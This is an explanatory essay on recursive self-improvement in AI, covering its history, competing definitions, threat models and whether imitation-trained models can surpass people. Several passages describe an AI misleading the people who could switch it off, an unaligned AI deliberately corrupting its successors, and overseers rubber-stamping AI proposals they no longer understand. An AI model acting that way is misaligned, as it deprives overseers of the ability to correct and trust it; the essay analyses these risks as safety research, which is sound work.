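# Recursive self-improvement in AI, and how its risks differ from those of AI that matches people

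## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help produce better AI systems, which in turn help produce still better ones. The idea is about sixty years old, but for most of that time it was discussed mainly by philosophers and a few computer scientists, because no AI system could do much useful AI research. AI companies now use their models to write much of their code and run some of their experiments. Some researchers think RSI poses a separate danger from AI that roughly matches people, because it might carry AI well past human ability before people had time to respond. How far that worry applies to anything happening today depends on what the term means, and writers have used it for at least five different things.

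### From the ultraintelligent machine to the seed AI

The argument starts with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Bookmate's extract from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*).

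In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord spells out a step that Good left implicit. He reads Good's passage as describing a chain in which each AI creates another that is better at AI research than itself. A chain of AIs creating AIs need not keep improving forever. In *Self-Improving AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall supposes that people can eventually create an artificial intellect equal to their own. That AI could create another at the same level, but it would not follow that either the people or the AI could improve themselves without limit.

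Good started with a machine already far more intelligent than people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) started with a less capable "seed AI", a single system designed to improve itself until it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky thought a very fast rise was the most likely outcome, and he advised anyone designing for safety to plan for the harder assumptions, including that a self-modifying system might begin open-ended improvement before it had general intelligence, and that the rise might take weeks or hours. He also popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and plausibly coined it, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists and AI researchers.

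The AI systems that now write code for their successors are neural networks, whereas the "seed AI" was expected to be a program built specifically to improve itself. *Recursive self improvement*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, still includes the expectation that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks than for such a program.

### The parts of an AI system

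Current AI systems get their abilities mainly from a neural network, not from source code that they could edit to improve themselves. The network is a very long calculation whose behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that training sets and people don't write by hand. People write the training code, which specifies the network's shape (its architecture) and the procedure for adjusting the weights, and they gather the training data. A scaffold, which is an ordinary program, gives the finished model tools, memory and instructions. All of this runs on chips, and their number and speed limit how large a model a company can train and how many copies it can run.

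*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), outlines the stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the network reads an enormous quantity of text, mostly by people, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training code then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 2.3 if that probability was 0.1, and about 0.7 if it was 0.5. The code works out how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the network is good at continuing human text, which requires it to learn a good deal of what the text is about.

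The model is then fine-tuned, partly on examples of good answers and increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio describes the kind of reinforcement learning that matters most for coding and mathematics. The model works on a problem whose answer a program can check, and when an attempt succeeds, training makes that kind of text more likely in future. People have to supply only the problem and a reliable check, not the route to the answer. Genewein and colleagues write that over the past year these later stages have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, and then more.

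A model's weights usually stay frozen once training ends, so it cannot make itself permanently smarter just by thinking. It can reason at length before answering and leave notes for later, but a lasting change requires someone or something to train it further or alter the system around it.

An AI could in principle improve any of these parts by writing better training code, generating or selecting better data, rewriting a scaffold, or helping to design chips. Genewein and colleagues call improvement through code and blueprints "genetic" and improvement through reusable data "memetic". They add a "cooperative" kind, in which groups of AI agents specialise and reinvest the resources they save. Their example of memetic improvement is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed. Some changes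 take effect sooner than others. A new scaffold can run within minutes, while a new model has to be trained first and a new chip has to be manufactured.

### Five things under one name

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the terms used from Good onwards and found that most were used only by the person who coined them. A few came into common use, and they describe rather different situations.

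A program can change itself without getting better at anything. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give the example of a polymorphic virus, malicious software that rewrites its own code. They use a scale from Yampolskiy (2015), *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. The bottom level is self-modification alone. The next is "weak" recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system performs better within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. In "strong" RSI, the system gets better at improving. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached this level.

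AI can also help people build the next AI without any system modifying itself. For example, an engineer might describe a feature and have a model write the code, or a researcher might choose an experiment and have a model run it. People still make the decisions, but they get more work done.

Full automation would remove the need for those people. Cunningham and colleagues define the threshold as the point where AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. They call this "automatability" because a company might still employ researchers after that point, either because it was slow to change or because the law required it. Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones Cunningham quotes, distinguishes two levels of automation without people: "adequacy", where machines could barely keep the work going alone, and "supremacy", where removing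 people would raise output.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster without added researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips. If its algorithms double in efficiency every twelve months, progress is exponential but not accelerating in this sense. Progress is accelerating if successive doublings take twelve months, then nine, then six. If they take twelve, then sixteen, then twenty-two, progress is slowing, which could happen even if AI did all the research. Real laboratories add chips and staff every year, so a faster pace there does not by itself show that AI is sustaining the acceleration.

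An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. Certain growth equations have this property, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it of a real system. The equations would stop fitting the system before its capability became infinite.

These five don't always occur together. Automation may not lead to acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or because experiments may have to wait for chips. Acceleration could also happen before full automation, while people still do some of the work, if each gain in AI raised their output enough. Good argued that a machine that can design machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues object to that inference.

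### Which of them is "recursive self-improvement"?

Ord uses the term about as broadly as possible. It covers research in which people still do almost all the work and research in which AI does all of it, whether the AI improves its own files or builds an entirely new system. It also applies whether the gains explode, only speed up progress by some multiple, or quickly fade. Using the term this way avoids prejudging the outcome, but it also means that RSI has plainly begun already, and saying so conveys little about how dangerous it is.

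*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic writes, "We are not there yet". The term is also used more loosely, even in reporting on Anthropic. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported the company's "early signs" of AI speeding up AI research and called that process recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has also written of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI*. Much of the difference between the two companies' statements is in how they use the term, not in the facts. Clark has since distinguished "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, from "prosaic" RSI, a compounding speed-up in AI labs' productivity; Cunningham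 records both definitions.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to drop the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which they can try to measure. They tentatively conclude that it is not happening now, though the feedback appears to be strengthening. Neither test seems sufficient on its own. A laboratory that ran for years without people but improved at a steady rate would fail the acceleration test, and one that accelerated while people still chose the goals would fail Anthropic's, yet both would matter. It seems best to keep the inclusive sense of "recursive self-improvement" and to call the case where AI does nearly all the work of finding, testing and adopting improvements *autonomous* recursive self-improvement.

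Genewein and colleagues use the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" "in a purely structural way", to mean that the process feeds back into itself. They make no claim about identity or consciousness, and say one could as well speak of "auto-improvement".

Salvaggio, writing in November 2026, thinks the word hides a practical problem. Every improvement loop needs a signal that separates better results from worse ones, and in an automated loop that signal stands in for a person's judgement. Code and mathematics supply good signals because a program can check the answers. This doesn't mean that models are gaining the other abilities research needs, such as recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. Salvaggio also points out that today's agents are mostly copies with the same training, and compares a closed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

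The structural reading does not answer this, because the dispute is about what counts as part of the system. Zhang and colleagues point out that a sheet of paper does not reproduce itself by going through a photocopier, because the copier is not part of the sheet. Similarly, if people write the tests and decide which changes to keep, then the whole laboratory, including its staff, is the system that improves itself. This is a serious objection to saying that *autonomous* RSI has arrived, but it does not apply to RSI in the inclusive sense. It would weaken if AI systems learned to produce trustworthy tests for open-ended work, which Genewein and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

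### Three cases

A compiler is a program that translates what programmers write into instructions that a processor can execute. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate itself. Suppose they add a rule that makes translated programs run faster. The old compiler translates the new version, which applies the rule to other programs but was itself translated without it. When the new version translates its own source code, it produces a compiler that also runs faster. When that compiler translates the same source code, it normally produces an identical file. The improvement stops because the compiler only carries out an idea that people had. This would count as RSI if the term meant any technology that contributes to its own improvement, but Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would then count too.

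A model that writes code for its successor is closer to what the companies mean. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure counts the quantity of code across the company's codebase in general, so it doesn't measure how much of the next model Claude designed. People still choose most of the goals. The systems here also don't change themselves, because a model's own weights stay the same while it works on another model's.

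The most literal case of self-improvement is an agent that edits its own scaffold, the program that directs it. A better scaffold may make the next edit easier to find. Zhang and colleagues discuss several research systems that rewrite their own scaffolds, but they stress that progress in these systems still depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people devised.

| Case | Ord: any AI contribution to better AI | Genewein and colleagues: AI research feeding back into AI | Anthropic: full automation | Cunningham and colleagues: self-sustaining acceleration |
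|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that compiles itself | No, since it is not AI | The right shape, but no AI | No | No, it stops at once |
| Model that writes code for its successor | Yes | Yes, in a weak form | Not while people set the goals | Only if gains outrun rising difficulty |
| Agent that edits its own scaffold | Yes | Yes, in a weak form | No | Only if edits keep making later gains come faster |

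The companies' warnings are about AI systems developing their successors, even though "self-improvement" most obviously describes a system improving itself.

### What a threat model adds

These definitions don't cover how anyone would be harmed. Explaining that requires a threat model, a term from computer security for an account of what could cause a harm, how, and past which safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take a similar approach in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, tracing a path from an initial failure through its spread to the failure of intervention and recovery. They insist that every step needs its own argument, since evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest.

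Ord raises the possibility that a single unaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) might deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. This would require an AI with such an aim, enough access to its successor's code or data to pass the aim on, a change that lasts through the successor's training, and developers who fail to notice. Of these four conditions, Anthropic's figure for merged code is evidence only about access.

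## Why might it be more dangerous than an AI that only matches people?

An AI with only human abilities could already cause serious harm, so anyone who calls recursive self-improvement a separate danger has to explain what it adds. The comparison is complicated because "human-like" has three meanings, and an AI can fit one without the others.

### Three senses of "human-like"

An AI may be human-like because it learned from human examples, as language models do in pretraining. It may be human-like in ability, doing about as well as a person at the same tasks. Or it may be human-like in how it thinks, reaching its answers by steps similar to a person's.

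An AI that matches people in one respect may differ from them in others, such as how it thinks or how fast it works. A chess program that searches millions of positions may play about as well as a club player, but it doesn't think like one. A language model learns from human text but can write a page in seconds. A detailed simulation of someone's brain would think like that person, but on a fast enough computer it might finish a year's thinking in a day.

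RSI is usually compared with a human-mimicking system, an AI that gets its abilities by reproducing what people do and stays near human level. Whether learning from people keeps an AI near their level is a separate question.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives a more exact scale of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Speed is treated separately, so a mind that only runs faster doesn't count as more intelligent. Chalmers thinks the argument also works without a single quantity called intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying capacity, which makes a system with more of it proportionately better at creating systems with more still. Programming ability might be self-amplifying. The ability to make weapons probably isn't,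 so it would grow quickly only if it increased along with an ability that is.

### What a human-level AI could already do

People can misuse an AI that does not improve itself. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended for someone who intends harm. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers it undeniable, after a number of hacking incidents, that present AI poses a significant risk to cybersecurity.

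An AI doesn't need superhuman ability to deceive people, since people deceive each other. Sienicki and Sienicki note that more resources or continued operation could help a system achieve its objective even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. Such a system might gain by misleading the people who could switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a capable AI won't necessarily seek power or resist intervention.

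An AI can also be copied. Training a person takes decades and yields one person, whereas a company can run the same trained model on as many chips as it can afford. Ten thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do about 100,000 person-years of work in a year, before any losses from duplicated work and poor coordination. Because copies can share a defect, a single error may affect many institutions at once if they all rely on the same model.

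These dangers would remain if RSI turned out to be impossible.

### The argument for a separate danger

No single author puts the argument in quite this form, but five premises recur among people who think RSI is a danger of its own:

1. The process does not stop at human level.
2. It leaves less time to respond.
3. Its products are harder to understand.
4. People drop out of its decisions.
5. Flaws pass from each system to its successors.

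Chalmers argues in two steps that AI could surpass humans. The first step, from human-level AI to AI beyond human level (AI+), requires an "extendible" method, one that developers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because although it produces human-level intelligence, getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes, may have the same limitation, since making an accurate emulation more accurate only produces a better copy of the same mind.

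The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example. A chain that starts at human level would get there in 49 generations, because 1.1^49 is about 107. But suppose a gain of 10% leads to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The chain could then continue forever without getting more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers accepts that the thesis might fail in this way, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

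Two kinds of evidence would help test this premise: whether AI systems find improvements that the best human researchers could not have found, and whether the gains stay as large when AI does more of the work. If the premise is false, RSI produces a very large supply of roughly human-level labour. That might transform the economy and be dangerous in all the ways above, but people would not face systems that outmatched them in every field.

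The main source for the premise about time is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom describes three ways AI could go from human level to superintelligence: a slow takeoff over decades or centuries, a moderate one over months or years, and a fast one over minutes to days. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and people would have to rely on preparations they had already made. A moderate takeoff would leave some room to adapt, though perhaps not enough, according to a reader's chapter summary also titled *Superintelligence* (2020).

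Bostrom reasons about speed with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom defines optimisation power as the effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make progress with a given amount of effort. He expects optimisation power to rise once AI reaches human level, at first because the achievement attracts money and talent. Later the system may reach what he calls the crossover, after which most of the effort comes from the system itself. He also thinks recalcitrance is likely to fall. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't rule out a slow one.

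The reading group's summariser was not persuaded. Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because extra hardware is cheap and a new AI could quickly read the mass of human writing, but developers would probably have used both on the way to human level. The crossover may also be a long way off. In the summariser's example, Google makes web search 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of that working time, so the next improvement arrives only slightly sooner.

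Even a moderate takeoff could be too quick for institutions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to make major decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to, with no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Two of the four dangers Ord lists are of this kind. The first is that RSI would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's efforts to understand what is happening. The second is that RSI would allow larger jumps in capability between releases, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

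The first premise, about time, depends on AI speeding up more than people's responses to it. If safety research and legislation also ran three times faster, a threefold speed-up in AI would leave people no further behind. But some responses can't be sped up like that. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's observation that greater intelligence cannot bring elections forward. Anthropic was explaining why most people would feel the effects of RSI only gradually, but the same fixed timetable applies to the voters and legislators who might want to respond. It would help to know whether building a defence after somebody discovers a dangerous ability takes longer than the gap between releases. If the premise about time fails, people can deal with RSI as they have dealt with other technologies, by making mistakes and correcting them.

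People might also be unable to understand what the AI is doing, even if they had more time. Conitzer describes three levels of outcome that participants at an October 2026 AI safety meeting seemed to have in mind. At the lowest, RSI produces a much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems easily but mostly stays in the digital world. At the next, AI runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms that people can follow. At the highest, it thinks in concepts that people lack. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may have preferences about dinner, but no explanation will get it to understand this choice. He doesn't know how anyone could argue that one level is more likely than another.

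Conitzer doubts the view that human intelligence is universal, meaning that a person with enough time can understand anything. He suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people understand intuitively, even though they can predict the results of its experiments. For AI, a useful test would be whether people who had studied how a system works could predict what it would do in new situations, and whether their predictions got worse as AI did more of the design. If the systems AI designed stayed understandable, people could inspect each one before letting it build the next, provided they had the time.

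The people overseeing a self-improving AI would have to be able to reject its proposals. Conitzer worries that if AI does all the work and people approve each step, the people might stop understanding the proposals but keep approving them because the AI argues that they are safe. He compares this with a judge deciding on bail after a computer program labels the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, researchers are unlikely to overrule a superhuman AI about the design of an even more capable one. Competition would also weaken oversight, because a company whose rival had removed its human reviewers would have a reason to remove its own.

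The number of human approvals would be poor evidence that people control the process, because approvals may be automatic. Better evidence would be how often reviewers reject proposals, whether the rejected proposals were in fact worse, and what happens when a reviewer asks for a delay. If people keep a working veto and use it, they can stop even a fast process that they only partly understand.

The premise about flaws covers both an AI that passes on a defect by accident, for instance by generating training data that contains its own errors, and an unaligned AI that does so deliberately, which is the third danger on Ord's list. Conitzer thinks that leaving the problem to AI systems that do research doesn't avoid it. If people hand over alignment research completely, building the AI that takes it over is their last piece of alignment work, and everything later depends on whether they did it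 well. He allows one possible exception, an AI that could faithfully simulate human beings and so keep consulting them, but this isn't feasible now.

Researchers could test whether models accidentally pass on their flaws by giving one model a known flaw, having it help train a second, and checking the second for the same flaw. If flaws tended to disappear from one system to the next, an early mistake would matter much less, because each new system would be another chance to get things right.

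Some of the five premises could be true even if others were false. For example, a process might stay slow enough to follow while its products became steadily harder to understand, or people might give up their decisions to an AI that was no better than they were. The argument is most worrying when all five hold, because a flawed system could then become much more capable before anyone noticed, and nobody would be able to correct it.

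The fourth danger on Ord's list, a winner-take-all lead, can arise even if the AI system has no flaws. Suppose two companies are three months apart. If the best systems double in capability every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If they double every month, it is eight times as capable. An AI that faithfully obeyed the leading company would then give that company a great deal of power over everyone else.

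Ord worries about these dangers, although he does not expect the most extreme outcome. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, he gave four ways self-improvement is a danger of its own, and reasons it might fail altogether. His interviewer, Wiblin, reports that Ord thinks it probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and stresses the "probably".

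### What AI researchers think

Many AI researchers share the worry, though not always for reasons that make RSI a separate danger. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, out of 182 they had invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other firms or nonprofits.

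Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They did not rank the risks, so the result doesn't show whether they consider it worse than any other particular risk. The interviewers' definition covered any system that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, so someone could be among the 20 without expecting AI development to proceed without people.

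In 18 of the interviews, the researcher said automated AI research would amplify all the other risks. "It just speeds up other threat models", said one, who worked at a nonprofit. In 17, the researcher feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, and in six, the researcher was concerned about concentration of power. The most common reason is consistent with the view that RSI brings the familiar dangers sooner and in a worse form, so it is not quite an argument for a separate danger.

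The sharpest split was between the companies and the universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles that would need new ideas. In sixteen interviews, researchers expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the possibility of RSI. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out false, whereas sceptics pointed out that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. One academic said that colleagues who raise the subject risk being seen as crackpots.

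They also disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Some feared that a precise threshold would miss the real danger and that nobody could enforce a vague one. Several of the doubters preferred to require companies to report on their progress, which would help only if outsiders could see what the companies were doing. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer about deployment, half expected companies to keep their research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

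Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 interviewees through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them from an AI safety training programme, so the sample was not random. People who agree to an interview on this subject have also probably thought about it more than most. Only one member of the three-person team sorted the answers into themes. The study is good evidence of why well-placed researchers worry, but only weak evidence of how common that worry is among researchers in the field.

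### Three test cases

A program might arrange components on chips better than any engineer and run on the chips it has laid out. Faster chips would let it search through more layouts, creating a loop of improvement. In a 2008 essay reprinted in his published debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson described sets of tools that improve one another in cycles like this. He thought such bursts usually run out quickly. The chip program's improvement would probably run out too, as its layouts approached the best possible ones. Its skill isn't self-amplifying in Chalmers's sense, because a faster search for layouts doesn't help it invent a better search program. Engineers can also measure a chip's speed and decide whether to manufacture it. The program would contribute to RSI in the inclusive sense, since faster chips help train every other AI, but it would pose little of the separate danger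 on its own.

A brain emulation running a thousand times faster than the original would think like a person but do a year's thinking in under nine hours. It could plan a crime, or a defence against one, before anyone noticed it was working on the problem. People would have much less time to respond, even without any self-improvement by the emulation. The emulation would not become more intelligent on its own, but Chalmers expects that emulations might bring AI+ sooner if they worked on it at high speed or in large groups, or if researchers learned from them how to modify a mind.

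Emulations that designed computer chips might speed themselves up. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version of this argument by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the designers experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the next six months. The total approaches four years, however many doublings there are. Chalmers says physical limits would end the process, but until then it would keep speeding up, even though none of the designers was cleverer than a person.

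The hardest case is an exact imitation of one AI researcher, running in a million copies. Each copy is human-like in all three senses, since it learned from a person, is as able as that person, and by assumption thinks in the same way. But no company employs anywhere near a million AI researchers. The copies would get in each other's way, but if output rose only with the square root of their number, they would still achieve a thousand times as much as one copy, like a large laboratory working around the clock.

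The distinction between RSI and AI that only matches people seems to disappear if copies of the human-level AI can do AI research. The copies could look for the extendible method that would take AI past human level, just as human researchers do. They would then be the first step of the recursive process, so an AI that only matched people would already carry the danger that RSI was supposed to add.

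One reply is that the case is a stage in the process, not a different kind of system. On their first day, the copies are human-level workers. People can understand their ideas at least as well as a colleague's, and no successor exists to inherit their flaws. They become part of a recursive process if the company has them improve AI rather than, say, answer customers' letters. Their results can then change the researchers themselves, which doesn't happen with human researchers. If a million copies halve the computing power they need, two million can run on the same chips. Ord calls this a "labour explosion", because the supply of labour can grow very quickly while the workers remain as intelligent as before. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent.

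If the reply is right, the distinction between AI that matches people and AI that improves itself still holds, but it is less reassuring. A company could not assume a model was safe merely because it was no better than the company's staff. It would also have to consider what copies of the model were working on and how soon they might produce something better. If that took ten years, people would have time to study human-level AI before they faced anything stronger. If it took three weeks, the distinction would still be real but of little practical use.

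## Is an AI that learns from people limited to what people can do?

Language models learn from text written by millions of people, so it seems natural to expect their abilities to level off at roughly human level. If that were true of AI that learns by imitation, the first premise of the argument for a separate danger would fail for the kind of AI that companies build.

Pretraining rewards a network for giving a high probability to whatever a person wrote next, whether or not it was correct. If 30% of people get a sum wrong, a perfect imitator gets it wrong 30% of the time too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this into a short proof. Suppose that *k* experts contribute equally to the training data, and that their average scores on some task are R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₖ. A perfect imitator gives each expert's answer with probability 1/*k*, so its own average score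 is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

The imitator's score is an average of the experts' scores, so it can't be higher than the best expert's. The proof assumes that every expert contributes equally to every kind of question. But in real text, physicists mostly write about physics and lawyers about law, so a model that copied both could outscore either of them on a test that covered both subjects. Its answers would draw on more knowledge than any one person has, but no more than people have collectively.

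### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three chess players each blunder in a third of all positions, but no two blunder in the same position. Choosing one player's move at random gives the right move two-thirds of the time, which is no better than any of them playing alone, while choosing the majority's move gives the right one every time.

A language model can do something similar through its temperature, a setting that controls how it chooses among options. At a temperature of 1, it picks each option in proportion to its probability. A lower temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them, which makes the most likely option even more likely. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, a temperature of 0.1 raises the first to about 90%.

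Zhang and colleagues tested this on small language models that learned chess by predicting the written moves of games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models never saw a board, and nobody gave them the rules. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

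At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of around 1500. This made the 1000 model at least 450 points stronger than anyone it had learned from, a gap at which the stronger player should score more than 90%. At a temperature of 1, the advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, probably those where a weak player is likely to blunder.

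The 1500 model did not play better than the people it learned from. The researchers suspect that random mistakes explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, although they could only measure it in common positions. Averaging works when people make different mistakes and enough of them know the right answer, but it repeats any misconception they all share. The researchers stress that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

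### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Anyone can choose two large prime numbers, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the two primes. Predicting the primes from the product is much harder, because it requires factoring. A network that can only guess has a loss of about 2.3 per digit, while one that could factor would have a loss of almost zero. Scientific papers contain milder cases. The writer copies a result from an instrument, but predicting that result from the description of the experiment requires understanding the physics.

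Pretraining therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a network has become as good as the people who wrote the text, but the network may not improve. It may never learn to factor numbers, for example, and may only guess. Even if it did learn to do something that people can't, it might not use that ability when asked a question, because it was trained to continue text as a person would.

Genewein and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think a model could learn a great deal from prediction. Predicting data well is equivalent to compressing it well, and they argue that pretraining a large enough network could approximate a universal predictor, which learns any pattern a computer could generate. They add that the case is neither complete nor conclusive. The ideal predictor cannot be computed, and today's models still have trouble with long-term planning and with learning after training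 ends.

They also describe an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that a model trained on human concepts can recombine them but not form new ones. They think it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, even with as much text as today's models get. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) similarly suggest that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by animism. They think people got past such ideas by running experiments and changing their minds. Nobody knows what the pre-Newtonian model would do, but if it only ever predicted text, it could not check a new idea against the world.

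### Learning from results

In Go, a program can test a strategy by playing it. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to predict expert players' moves, then learned from games against itself. In March 2016, a version of it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and used no human games.

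AlphaGo Zero has one network, which takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. This search takes about 0.4 seconds and usually finds stronger moves than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network towards the search's choices and the actual winner, which makes the next search stronger. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss for each position is

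(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a defeat), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the probability the search gave to each move, and p is the network's own probability for that move. The second part is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, except that the network imitates its own search instead of a person.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0. The two programs differed in too many ways for the score to show the effect of human games alone. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning method and network design, but it started from human games and used some features people had chosen by hand. Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games had not kept it at human level.

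The researchers also trained a network of the same design only on human games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours. A network can predict moves well by learning people's habits and mistakes, which don't help it win. The human games came mostly from amateurs, which put imitation at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. Playing better doesn't always mean playing less like people. The larger AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than the smaller one and predicted professional moves slightly better, at 51.3%.

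AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and came to play some that professionals had not known. But its programmers gave it the exact rules, so it could simulate any line of play, and every game had a definite winner. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such programs never progressed from closed problems to the open-ended ones that people mostly face.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

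Language models, like the original AlphaGo, start from human examples and then learn from results. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the basic version, in which the reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the reasoning resembles a person's.

Silver and Sutton expect this kind of learning to take over from imitation, in what they call the "era of experience". Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also argue that the reward has to come from the world. If an expert judges each plan in advance, the AI can't learn a strategy whose value the expert fails to see.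 For instance, they would reward a health assistant for changes in the user's resting heart rate, not for advice that a doctor liked.

Most of their examples are hypothetical, and the health assistant shows why progress may be slower in such cases than in mathematics. A heart rate takes weeks to respond to advice and depends on much else, whereas a proof checker can check a proof almost at once. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on checkable answers a bottleneck for the whole method.

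Even where answers are easy to check, researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

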